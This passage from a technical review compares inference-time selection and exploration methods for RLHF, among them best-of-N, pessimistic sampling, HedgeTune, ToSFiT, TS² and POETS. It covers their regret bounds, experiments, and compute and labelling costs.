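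A change to the example shows how both results can hold. Suppose ordinary responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and one response in 1,000 is excellent, with a true and predicted reward of 0.9. The flawed response is still one in 10,000, with a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 1. A high expected reward requires finding an excellent response, and best-of-N needs thousands of samples to do that reliably. Its best N is about 2,300, which gives an expected reward of 0.65 and picks the flawed response 21% of the time. A rule that drew many samples and chose at random among those with a predicted reward of at least 0.9 would pick the flawed response about 9% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.82.

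A response that beats 99% of the others has a win rate of 99%, so finding a better one could add at most one percentage point. The best of 100 samples wins 98% of the time, while the rule that did well on expected reward wins 91%. According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier lower bound doesn't carry over to win rate because it relies on rare responses with very high rewards, which hardly affect win rate.

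The two analyses also agree when a response is either right or wrong, as in a maths exercise with a known answer, because expected reward and win rate then amount to the same thing. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case for a well-chosen N, provided π* never makes any response much more likely than the reference model does. A π* that picks evenly among the correct answers meets this condition if correct answers are not too rare, but a strongly tilted π* can easily violate it. For example, with normally distributed rewards cut off at 5 standard deviations, a tilt of β = 2 has a C of about 55, but the largest ratio of π*'s probabilities to the reference model's is about 3,000.

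The right goal depends on the use. Sriraman and Block argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of two responses is meaningful and a numerical true reward may not exist. That goes a little too far, because Skalse and colleagues showed that the size of the gaps between rewards can be inferred from how often raters make mistakes. But large gaps are hard to estimate this way because raters almost never err on them, and the two results differ because of large gaps. For a chatbot that competes on people's preferences, win rate is the more natural goal. Regret in bandit theory adds up lost reward, so the theory behind Thompson sampling uses the same goal as Huang and colleagues.

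### Rules that tolerate a large N

Huang and colleagues' remedy separates the two jobs of N. Their rule, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, aims to sample from

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/γ)

where γ sets the caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights grow in a straight line with the reward, while those of the tilted distribution grow exponentially. In the running example, with r₁ and γ = 1, λ is 0 and the rule gives B 67%, A 33% and C nothing. The tilted distribution with β = 1 also gives B 67%, but leaves 9% for C.

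The rule runs in three steps:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ that makes the average weight equal to one.
2. Go through N responses in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one extra sample if none is accepted.

This is the optimum for a penalty on the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 when C is the new policy's own coverage coefficient. The penalty limits the effect of reward errors because the average error under any policy is at most √(C ε²). With the right γ, the rule's shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant, and the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The rule requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, whereas the optimal N for best-of-N is proportional to ε^(−2/3).

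Sriraman and Block's simpler remedy is to draw N responses and return one at random from the N/M that score highest. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, the choice is among the top ten. Increasing N with M fixed only makes the cut-off more accurate, so the exposure to errors stays roughly that of best-of-M. The drawback is a little distance from the reference model. In the limit of many samples, the method matches sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold, a rule that Beirami and colleagues analysed. For a threshold that admits the top 1%, they get a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and a win rate of 99.5%. At equal KL divergence, best-of-N has the higher win rate.

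In the first example, one response in 10,000 is flawed and the rest are worth up to 0.8. These rules compare as follows on that example when each has a good setting and unlimited samples.

| Rule | Chance of the flawed response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 15 | 2.4% | 0.72 |
| Pessimistic rule, γ = 0.002 | 1.3% | 0.77 |
| Best of 100 | 1.0% | 0.78 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1.0% | 0.79 |

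Best-of-N loses almost nothing here when N is well tuned, but that requires knowing to stop at N = 100, and the right N may differ from prompt to prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic rule on school maths, harder maths and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, with up to 8,192 responses per question and four reward models. When Phi-3-Mini answered the school maths problems and the weakest reward model scored the answers, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because it used the best γ for each task while N stayed at 8,192. Sriraman and Block interpret the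 same experiments as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly does better. All the answers were either right or wrong, a case in which theory predicts little difference, so the experiments leave open whether pessimism helps with essays or advice.

Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments for their own rule. They prove that the pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate, but they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers can tune N.

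### Choosing how hard to select

If the true reward rises and then falls with N, one could simply find the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold and offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for locating it. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks u, and solves for the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising. For best-of-N the condition is

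∫ r_true(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

where r_true(u) is the true reward of the response with rank u.

They apply the same idea to soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β r). At β = 0 it returns an ordinary sample, and as β grows it approaches best-of-N. The condition for when to stop raising β is easier to interpret. It is met when, among the responses the system now selects, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward.

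The procedure relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses ranked by the proxy between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1% are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Best-of-N's expected reward is then 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The claim does hold for best-of-N if the true reward rises and then falls as proxy rank increases. Individual prompts may not meet this condition. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the gold score of the chosen answer fell and then recovered as N grew. Computing the curve over the whole range of N is therefore safer than trusting the first solution of the equation. The expected true reward can also improve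 steadily under the theorem, so reward hacking is not inevitable, although Khalaf and colleagues call it that.

Their other proposal, Best-of-Poisson, makes the number of samples random. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and returns the best of n′ + 1 responses. Averaging the best-of-n weights over the Poisson distribution gives

weight(u) = (μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1))

which is close to an exponential in u. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same expected reward, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution by at most 0.007 nats. That is impressive, but the calculation assumes rewards that are uniformly distributed, so the target is a tilt by rank. The RLHF target tilts by the reward itself, and converting rewards to ranks changes it. Plain best-of-N is also already within about 0.02 nats of the rank-based optimum. The practical benefit of Best-of-Poisson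 is a dial that turns smoothly, whereas N jumps from 1 to 2 to 3.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top 5%. When N was about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β had a 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-N. They then used the responses from Coste and colleagues' study with newly trained 44-million-parameter reward models. Again, a suitable β kept the true reward at its peak as N grew. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best β was zero.

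The calibration requires true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once from a larger reward model or a language model acting as judge. That is reasonable if the judge takes too much compute to run on every answer, but any bias it shares with the reward model will bias the threshold. The calibration also gives only one setting, chosen for an average prompt, while the danger varies between prompts.

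### One candidate set for the whole ensemble

Each member of an ensemble has its own ranking and its own best-of-N distribution. Neither these distributions nor their average can make a response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model. Thompson sampling over N candidates therefore has the same limit for any posterior.

In the running example, exact Thompson sampling chooses C whenever it draws r₃, which is 25% of the time. If the reference model generates C 1% of the time, Thompson sampling with best-of-N chooses C about 1% of the time with four candidates and 16% with 100. If the reference model generates C one time in a million, Thompson sampling with 100 candidates chooses C about once in 40,000 rounds. In nearly all the rounds that draw r₃, the system then chooses A, which r₃ ranks second, and learns nothing about C.

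Sharing one candidate set among all K members takes N responses instead of K × N, and each member still finds a response that outranks N/(N + 1) of the reference model's output on average. But no member can choose a response that is missing from the shared set. If responses A, B and C each have probability 1/3, a set of four contains all three only 44% of the time, so in most rounds some of the choices that members would otherwise make are unavailable. At N = 16, the set contains all three 99.5% of the time.

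The regret bounds also fail when the proposer rarely samples the best response. If that response has a 0.1% chance per sample and N is 100, it is missing from about 90% of the candidate sets. Even an ensemble that had learned the true reward exactly would lose reward in those rounds, so with a fixed proposer the regret grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

The case for a small N is weaker when the system collects feedback. Huang and colleagues assume a fixed reward model and leave exploration with access to the true reward to future work. In the first example, a system that serves users should stop at about 100 samples. A system that collects labels could draw 10,000, because the flawed response would then reach a rater in most rounds, and a few rejections would correct the score. The pessimistic rules are poorly suited to collecting labels because they avoid rare responses with high scores,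 which most need a label. With real text, there may be so many kinds of flawed response that a very large N would use up the labelling budget on them.

Sampling N candidates instead of one raises a rare response's chance of appearing among them by at most a factor of N. A proposer that learns from the labels, as in SEA, can raise that chance much further.

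## 2025 to 2026: learning or sampling the maximiser instead of searching for it

SEA trains its language model partly on labels from randomly drawn reward heads, but it still has to pick each response from 20 candidates. Some newer methods avoid this search. One trains a generator until its ordinary samples are approximately Thompson samples. Another samples a response from the tilted distribution of the drawn reward function instead of taking the argmax.

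### A generator that writes Thompson samples

Thompson sampling gives each response exactly as often as that response comes out best in a draw from the posterior. This frequency is the response's probability of maximality:

PoM(y | x) = P( r(x, y) = max over y′ of r(x, y′) ), with r drawn from p(r | D)

In the example with four equally likely reward functions, the PoM is 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. A language model also assigns a probability to every response. If those probabilities matched the PoM, one sample from the model would be a Thompson sample, with no need to draw a reward function or search for its maximiser. In October 2025, Menet and colleagues proposed training a model towards the PoM, a method they called Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning (ToSFiT).

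The PoM of a text can't serve as a training target directly, because computing it involves a maximum over all other texts. ToSFiT instead maximises an objective that O'Donoghue and Lattimore introduced in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (2021):

V(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) ( μ(x, y) + σ(x, y) √(−2 ln π(y | x)) )

Here μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the response's reward. The second term is a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain, and it is larger for responses that the generator rarely produces. The bonus is 3.0σ for a response that the generator produces with probability 0.01, 1.2σ at probability 0.5, and zero at probability 1, when the generator always produces the same response.

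The square root comes from a property of Gaussian variables. In any event with probability p, a Gaussian reward's average exceeds its overall mean by at most σ √(−2 ln p). For example, the top 1% of draws average 2.7σ above the mean, and the formula allows 3.0σ. The expected reward of the best response is a sum over responses, each contributing its PoM times its average reward in the draws where it is best. Applying the inequality to each of those averages gives

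E( max over y of r(x, y) ) ≤ V(PoM) ≤ max over π of V(π)

The maximum of V is thus an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. For 100 independent responses with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, this maximum is σ √(2 ln 100), about 3.0σ, while the best of the 100 has an expected reward of 2.5σ.

The policy that maximises V only approximates the PoM, and it leans towards responses whose rewards are uncertain. In the four-function example, if each response's reward is treated as Gaussian with its mean and standard deviation across the four functions, this policy produces A 8% of the time, B 55% and C 37%.

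V also depends only on the standard deviation of each response's reward, not on how the rewards vary together. In the earlier case, response A has a known reward of 0 and ten others have rewards with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Thompson sampling chooses A 18% of the time if the ten rewards are independent and 84% if they move together. The maximiser of V never chooses A either way. This error is corrected quickly when the rewards move together, because scoring one response then reduces σ for all ten.

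### The training loop

ToSFiT models the reward as a Gaussian process that is linear in a fixed vector of features, much like the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*. The procedure starts from a pretrained model with a prompt that describes the task:

1. Sample 16 responses, observe their scores, and fit the scale and offset of the reward model's prior.
2. Sample 16 new responses, compute μ and σ for each, and take one gradient step that increases V.
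3. Observe the score of one of these responses (or several, if the evaluations can run in parallel), update the posterior, and return to step 2.

To take the gradient step, ToSFiT gives each response the pseudo-reward

μ + σ (u − 1/u), where u = √(−2 ln π(y | x))

and compares it with the average for the other 15 responses. Training makes responses above that average more likely and the rest less likely. The term 1/u appears because changing a response's probability also changes its bonus. At a probability of 0.01 the pseudo-reward is μ + 2.7σ, and at 0.5 it is μ + 0.3σ. After Menet and colleagues divide these differences by their spread, the update has the same form as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. Existing training code therefore needs little change.

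V is concave in the response probabilities, so it has no false peaks if each probability can move freely. But training changes network weights, which affect many probabilities at once, and V may still have false peaks as a function of the weights.

Menet and colleagues also multiply the fitted σ by four, because fitting the prior to a few observations can underestimate the uncertainty. They chose this factor on a toy task, so the bonus in their experiments is partly tuned rather than taken directly from the posterior.

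### What imperfect training adds to the regret

The regret bound has one term for exact maximisation of V and another for falling short of it:

Regret(T) ≤ √(c H T γ_T) + E Σ_t ( max V_t − V_t(π_t) )

The constant c depends on the observation noise, and H is the generator's average entropy. γ_T is the most information that T observations could provide about the reward, and it grows as d log T for d linear features. To prove the bound, Menet and colleagues replace the unknown best reward in each round with max V_t, which is at least as large in expectation. The difference between max V_t and the generator's mean reward is the sum of the training gap and the generator's average bonus. The total bonus grows slowly because σ shrinks with each observation.

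The earlier bound for the exact method grew with the square root of the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for 10^500 texts. The new bound depends on the generator's entropy instead. A uniform generator over those texts has an entropy of 1,151 nats, while a language model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 50% has about 69 nats. The lower entropy makes the first term of the new bound four times smaller.

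The second term is harder to control. If training leaves a gap of 0.05 in every round, the regret grows by 0.05 per round. Nobody can measure this gap for text, because max V_t is also a maximum over all possible responses.

Two experiments support the expectation that a good starting point helps. In a quantum circuit task, removing the number of qubits from the prompt made the results much worse. In a text task, a high learning rate improved answers at first, but the model then forgot what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving. This is in some tension with the theory, because the bound improves as the generator gets closer to the exact maximiser of V, but in practice the generator must also stay close to its pretrained state, and V contains no penalty for leaving it.

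### Password resets, proteins and quantum circuits

Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with generators of roughly 0.7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Score to maximise | Features for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "How do I reset my password?" | Similarity to a hidden reference answer, measured by an embedding model | The first 256 numbers of the same embedding |
| Protein sequence | Predicted thermal stability | Average token embedding from ProtGPT2, a protein language model |
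| Circuit on six qubits | Low energy of the resulting quantum state | 210 measurable properties of the state, and whether the code is valid |

They compared ToSFiT with seven other methods. The one most like best-of-N draws 1,000 candidates in advance and runs ordinary Thompson sampling on them. It found good solutions faster than unguided generation, but it could not consider any outside that set. Two others, actor critic and soft actor critic, train the generator the same way as ToSFiT, but actor critic maximises only the mean reward and soft actor critic adds a constant bonus for diversity. The remaining methods were unguided generation, two kinds of evolutionary search, and FIBO, which prompts a language model to carry out Thompson sampling using past solutions and their scores.

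ToSFiT reached the highest scores for a given number of evaluations on all three tasks, averaged over 25 random seeds. Actor critic is the most useful comparison because the two methods differ mainly in the uncertainty bonus. Actor critic tended to collapse to a narrow range of outputs, while ToSFiT stayed diverse as long as σ was large.

The added computation was small. In protein search with batches of 16, each round took 1.08 seconds to generate sequences, 0.21 seconds to fine-tune the generator and a third of a millisecond to update the reward model. The better samples more than made up for the 19% that fine-tuning added to generation time. Taking several gradient steps per round used more compute but needed fewer evaluations.

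These tasks suit the method unusually well. In the text and circuit tasks, the hidden score is close to a weighted sum of the reward model's input features, so the reward model's uncertainty estimates should be far more reliable than they would be for human taste. The scores contain no noise, and each run optimises the answer to a single prompt. Menet and colleagues also report the best score found so far, whereas the theorem bounds the reward lost over all rounds.

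### From scores to comparisons

In RLHF, the feedback would be comparisons rather than scores, so the exact update of the Gaussian process would no longer apply. A Laplace approximation could replace it, as could the mean and standard deviation across an ensemble, which Menet and colleagues list among future directions. The pair to compare would be easy to collect, because two independent samples from a generator that matched the PoM would be the pair that double Thompson sampling selects. The generator would also have to learn the PoM for many prompts at once, including prompts without feedback.

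A less obvious problem is that each reward function's zero point is arbitrary. The choice of zero point doesn't affect Thompson sampling, but it changes σ and therefore V. If we shift each of the four functions so that B always scores 0, B has no uncertainty. The maximiser of V then produces A 55% of the time, C 45% and B never, although B is still the response most likely to be best. An RLHF version would need a convention for the zero point, such as subtracting each member's average score over the reference model's responses to the prompt.

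Response length raises another difficulty, because the bonus depends on the probability of an exact string. If every token has a probability of 50%, a 100-token response gets a bonus of 11.8σ and a 400-token response gets 23.5σ. Taken literally, the formula would favour longer responses whenever σ is similar, and reward models already tend to score long responses too highly.

Coste and colleagues subtracted a measure of disagreement to avoid overrated responses, whereas ToSFiT adds one to find them. Adding this bonus is reasonable while raters can correct the reward model, but a developer would want to remove it before giving the generator to users.

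### Sampling from a drawn reward function

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, change what counts as success. The system no longer tries to give the best response every time. It tries to sample from the tilted distribution of the true reward. Their Bayesian algorithm, Thompson Sampling for Sampling (TS²), differs from Thompson sampling only in its second step:

draw r from p(r | D), then sample y with probability π_ref(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

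For the four-function example with a uniform reference model, the methods choose as follows:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Maximiser of V | 8% | 55% | 37% |
| Maximiser of V, with B fixed at 0 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| TS², β = 1 | 35% | 40% | 24% |
| TS², β = 5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't affect TS², because the constant cancels in Z. The target also includes the reference model, so gibberish stays rare unless a sampled reward function scores it extremely highly.

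Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh measure performance by sampling regret. With π_t as the distribution used in round t and π_true as the tilted distribution of the true reward,

SRegret(T) = (1/β) Σ_t KL(π_t ‖ π_true)

Each term is exactly how far π_t falls short of the optimum on the RLHF objective. For TS², the paper bounds the average shortfall over rewards drawn from the prior.

### Why the uncertainty is squared

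Given the data so far, the true reward function and the drawn one are two independent draws from the same posterior. Call them r₁ and r₂ and their tilted distributions π₁ and π₂. Writing out the KL divergence produces a difference between log Z₁ and log Z₂, which averages to zero because the two draws are interchangeable. Exchanging the labels and averaging the two versions then gives

E( KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ) = (β/2) E Σ_y ( π₁(y) − π₂(y) ) ( r₁(y) − r₂(y) )

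The second bracket is the disagreement between the draws, and the first is the effect of that disagreement on the responses. When β is fixed and the disagreement is small, the first bracket is roughly proportional to β times the disagreement. The product is therefore roughly quadratic in the disagreement, so halving the uncertainty cuts the sampling regret to about a quarter.

With an argmax, by contrast, a tiny error can move all the probability from one response to another if their rewards are nearly equal. The loss from a wrong choice then equals the gap between the rewards, which can be nearly as large as the error.

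Suppose the uncertainty after t rounds is 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, these values add up to about 199 and their squares to about 9.8. Over a million rounds, the sums are about 1,998 and 14.4. The first sum grows as √T, like ordinary regret, and the second grows as ln T, like sampling regret at fixed β.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove both kinds of bound for TS². With D as a measure of how hard the reward functions are to learn, the sampling regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

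min( √(D T), β D )

They prove the same for a second algorithm, which tilts the reference model by the highest plausible reward of each response.

### What happens as β grows

The second bound is smaller only when T exceeds β² D. As β grows, TS² approaches ordinary Thompson sampling, and the logarithmic guarantee starts later. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simple bandit with M separate actions, this change from one bound to the other is not a weakness of the proof, because lower bounds nearly match the upper ones on both sides of β = √(T/M). With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at β = 10.

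For a linear reward with d features, D is about d². Asghari and colleagues' best system used about 20,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons and β = 5, the logarithmic bound would be smaller than the square-root bound only for D below 800, or about 28 features. RLHF often uses a larger β. Coste and colleagues' KL penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.01 correspond to β = 5 and β = 100, and at β = 100, D would have to be below 2. These figures ignore constants and depend on the scale of the reward, but they suggest that the square-root bound is still the smaller one for much of practical RLHF.

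Low sampling regret also doesn't mean that users get the best response. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the regularised objective may do poorly on ordinary regret. In the running example, suppose r₁ is the true reward and the system has learned it exactly. At β = 1, the tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.58, while B has a reward of 2. The sampling regret is zero, but the ordinary regret grows by 0.42 every round. At β = 5, it grows by less than 0.01 per round.

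The softer target also weakens the case for an ensemble. A tilted distribution gives every response some probability, so sampling from it continues to produce data about responses that the current estimate underrates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for a system that fits one reward estimate to comparisons and samples from its tilted distribution, with no measure of uncertainty. This works because the KL penalty keeps every possible optimal policy within a bounded ratio of the reference model.

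That ratio grows exponentially with β. For direct scores between 0 and 1, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's bound for a family that includes greedy sampling is e^β / 2 times the bound for TS². This factor is 1.4 at β = 1, 74 at β = 5 and about 11,000 at β = 10. Comparing upper bounds can't prove that greedy sampling does worse, but in the limit of hard maximisation it can fail to ever find the best response. Uncertainty estimates should therefore matter more when the system optimises harder.

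### The cost of an exact sample

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh assume that the system can sample exactly from the tilted distribution, and they report no experiments. The probabilities can't be calculated directly because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. Rejection sampling avoids this sum by drawing responses from the reference model until it accepts one. It accepts each with probability exp(β (r − r_max)), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 5, this takes about 90 draws per response at β = 1, 3,000 at β = 2 and 37,000 at β = 3.

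Soft best-of-N with one randomly drawn ensemble member is a natural approximation, but a strong tilt again needs a very large N. The regret bound doesn't cover the approximation error.

Training a generator moves this computation out of response time. Once the generator has learned the target distribution, each response takes one ordinary sample, as with a model trained to imitate best-of-N. But every new comparison changes the posterior and therefore the target, so training has to continue. Training a new policy for each drawn reward function would require a full reinforcement learning run for every Thompson sample. ToSFiT avoids this by learning one distribution for the whole posterior. The alternative is to keep one policy for each ensemble member and update them all as data arrive.

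### One policy for each member

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, take this second route and dispense with separate reward models. They use the fact behind DPO, that a policy trained with a KL penalty implies a reward function. Each policy is by definition the tilted distribution of its own implied reward. If the implied reward functions resemble draws from the posterior, picking a policy at random and sampling one response from it is TS². Training repeats three steps:

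1. For each response in a batch, pick a policy at random, let it write the response, and observe the score.
2. For each policy, give every response a random whole-number weight with an average of 1. About 37% of the weights are zero, as in bootstrapping, and the weights stay fixed if training reuses the batch later.
3. Adjust each policy so that the differences between its implied rewards match the differences between the observed scores.

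The third step subtracts the batch average from every reward, which removes the unknown log Z from the implied reward. At β = 1, if one response scores 1 and another 0, a perfect fit makes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's 2.7 times as large for the first response as for the second. The gradient again matches GRPO's up to scaling, so ordinary GRPO amounts to POETS with a single policy.

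The policies share nearly all their weights, but each has its own low-rank adapter on the layer that turns the final features into token probabilities. Menet and colleagues measured 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory with 16 policies than with one. They report that POETS had the best sample efficiency of the methods they compared, including ToSFiT, on protein, molecule and quantum circuit design tasks. POETS also outperformed GRPO on maths and coding problems, especially when training reused old batches, which made a single policy overfit.

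POETS's regret bound grows as √T, but it covers exact Thompson sampling with a KL penalty and a Gaussian prior, not the bootstrapped policies. The evidence that the policies' disagreement measures ignorance comes from molecular design, where the variance of the implied rewards was almost perfectly correlated with the squared error. Gleave and Irving's rank correlation of 0.36 for language reward models came from a much harder test, which used a learned stand-in for human preferences instead of a fixed scoring program. POETS also adds no random prior functions, which Osband and colleagues found essential where data are missing, and all its policies use the same features.

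Adapting POETS to human comparisons looks simple in theory. Replacing the squared error in step 3 with the Bradley-Terry loss turns each policy's training into DPO on its own reweighted comparisons. Two randomly picked policies could then generate the two responses for the next rater. The POETS experiments all use numerical scores, so they don't show whether 16 policies trained this way would disagree in useful ways about what people prefer.

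## What the ensemble and the candidates cost in compute

The compute needed for an ensemble of 100 reward models and 16 candidates per prompt depends mainly on how much of the network has to run again for each member and each candidate. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum.

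A model with 9 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^12 operations to generate a response of 500 tokens. Generating 16 candidates takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes about as many. The table compares ways of scoring the 16 candidates with every member of an ensemble, assuming two bytes of memory per weight.

| Reward model | Operations to score 16 candidates | Memory for the weights |
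|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.4 × 10^14 | 18 GB |
| 100 separate models | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1,800 GB |
| 100 adapters on a shared backbone | About 1.4 × 10^16 | 18 GB plus the adapters |
| 100 heads on a shared backbone | 1.4 × 10^14 plus about 10^10 | Under 19 GB |

The last row uses the design of Asghari and colleagues, whose 100 heads add less than 5% to the parameters of a 9-billion-parameter model. The heads read only the final vector, so they run once per response, while the backbone runs on all 500 tokens. Their share of the operations is therefore 500 times smaller than their share of the parameters, or about 0.01%. Adapters save memory but hardly any operations, because each one changes the features and so needs its own pass through the backbone. A weight-averaged model needs no more operations than the first row.

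The compute needed for scoring also depends on the selection rule. Double Thompson sampling usually needs only two members per prompt, so even with 100 separate models, scoring the candidates takes about 2.9 × 10^14 operations. Choosing the pair with the most variable win probability needs all 100 members every time. Under either rule, every member still has to be trained on the new labels.

### What the rule leaves out

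Generating a response takes the same number of operations as scoring it but much more time. A reward model can process all 500 tokens at once, but a language model has to finish each token before starting the next, and for each one the GPU must read all 18 GB of weights from memory. At close to the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a GPU reads 3 terabytes and performs 10^15 operations per second, so reading the weights 500 times takes 3 seconds. The arithmetic for generating all 16 candidates takes 0.14 seconds, and so does scoring them.

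Generating 16 candidates together takes hardly longer than generating one, because the GPU reads the weights once per step for the whole batch. Memory limits the batch size, since the GPU also stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished response. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports fitting at most 120 responses at a time on an H100 with 80 GB, using language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

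The rule also leaves out the prompt. A language model can process a 500-token prompt once and share the result among all 16 candidates, but a reward model that reprocesses the prompt with each response does twice the work. Finally, attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which adds little compute at 500 tokens but a lot at 50,000.

### Compute against labels

Asghari and colleagues' best system matched the offline pipeline with a tenth of the labels, and it also generated fewer responses for labelling. It generated 16 candidates for each of 20,000 prompts, or 320,000 responses, while the offline pipeline generated two for each of 200,000 prompts, or 400,000.

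This comparison leaves out the samples for policy updates. After each batch of 64 labels, the active system takes another 64 prompts and samples 16 responses to each, which adds 320,000 responses. The offline pipeline samples a new pair for each prompt when it trains the policy, which adds 400,000. The active system scores far more responses, because it scores each labelled prompt's candidates both before choosing the pair and after updating the reward model. But it trains on fewer responses, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with two for scoring.

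| Responses | 20,000 labels, 16 candidates | 200,000 labels, 2 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for labelling | 320,000 | 400,000 |
| Generated for policy updates | 320,000 | 400,000 |
| Scored | 960,000 | 400,000 |
| Used to train the reward model | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Used to train the policy | 160,000 | 400,000 |
| Total operations, at 500 tokens each | 2.0 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^19 |

These totals are reconstructed from an incomplete description and exclude failed runs and tuning. They suggest using fewer labels did not require more compute.

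The imbalance between labels and compute is clearer in prices. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55 and uses the lower figure. An earlier project had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to attack a language model, and the paper divides that sum by the number of conversations in the project's dataset. The result is a guess at the cost of similar work and covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, with annotators taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) arrives at $0.67 from a cloud service's price per word.

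Banerjee and colleagues price an 8-billion-parameter model at commercial rates of $0.08 per million tokens generated and $0.05 per million tokens read. At those rates, generating and scoring 16 candidates costs about a tenth of a cent. A human comparison costs 1,250 times as much if it is priced at $1.30, and about 100 times as much at $0.10. At $1.30 each, the 20,000 labels would cost $26,000, compared with about $20 for their candidates, and the offline pipeline's 200,000 labels would cost $260,000.

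It therefore makes sense to sample many candidates per prompt while collecting labels. Raising N from 16 to 100 adds about half a cent per prompt, or 0.4% of the price of a $1.30 label, so it pays for itself if it makes the average label 0.4% more useful. Scoring the 320,000 candidates with 100 separate reward models would add only about $800. Memory is a stronger reason than scoring cost to use heads on a shared backbone, because separate models would need 1,800 GB for their weights and even more for training.

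Generating the candidates can cost more than the label when a large model writes long responses. For example, 16 candidates of 20,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $3.20.

The active system waits for 64 new labels before each update, so collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. The simulated rater answered immediately, but human raters would take longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, or roughly one batch of 64 per working hour. At that speed the 313 rounds would take about eight weeks, and the GPUs would be idle for most of that time unless other jobs could use them. The offline pipeline doesn't have to wait for labels between updates, but its 200,000 labels would take the same team a year and a half.

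### Buying labels with compute

A language model can also replace the rater. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put the price of an AI label at $0.06 in 2023. Banerjee and colleagues created synthetic comparisons, including the prompts and both responses, for $0.0102 each on a helpfulness task. Generating the responses cost $15.56 for the whole dataset, while judging 105,882 pairs cost $1,053, because a 32-billion-parameter judge voted 32 times on each pair, at about $0.0003 per vote.

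They then trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic comparisons. On the helpfulness task, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, but most of the improvement came in the first few hundred dollars, and then progress stalled or reversed. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models overtook their best synthetic versions on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. A language model also judged the final win rates, so the results may favour responses that another language model selected.

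If AI labels stop helping early because one judge keeps supplying the same information, a few human labels on well-chosen pairs could add what is missing. Banerjee and colleagues tested only a cruder mixture, which split a $13,000 budget between human and AI labels without selecting pairs. It generally did worse than the better source alone. They leave small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

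### Costs that recur with every request

A developer generates the candidates for labelling only once, but using best-of-16 to answer users takes 2.9 × 10^14 operations for every request, 32 times as many as generating a single response. After about 70,000 requests, the extra operations exceed the active system's entire training budget of 2.0 × 10^19. A popular service could receive that many requests within an hour.

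A system that learns from live users needs compute for both the ensemble and the extra candidates. It can limit this by exploring on only a small share of requests, but if one request in a hundred uses 16 candidates and the rest use one response, total computation still rises by 31%.

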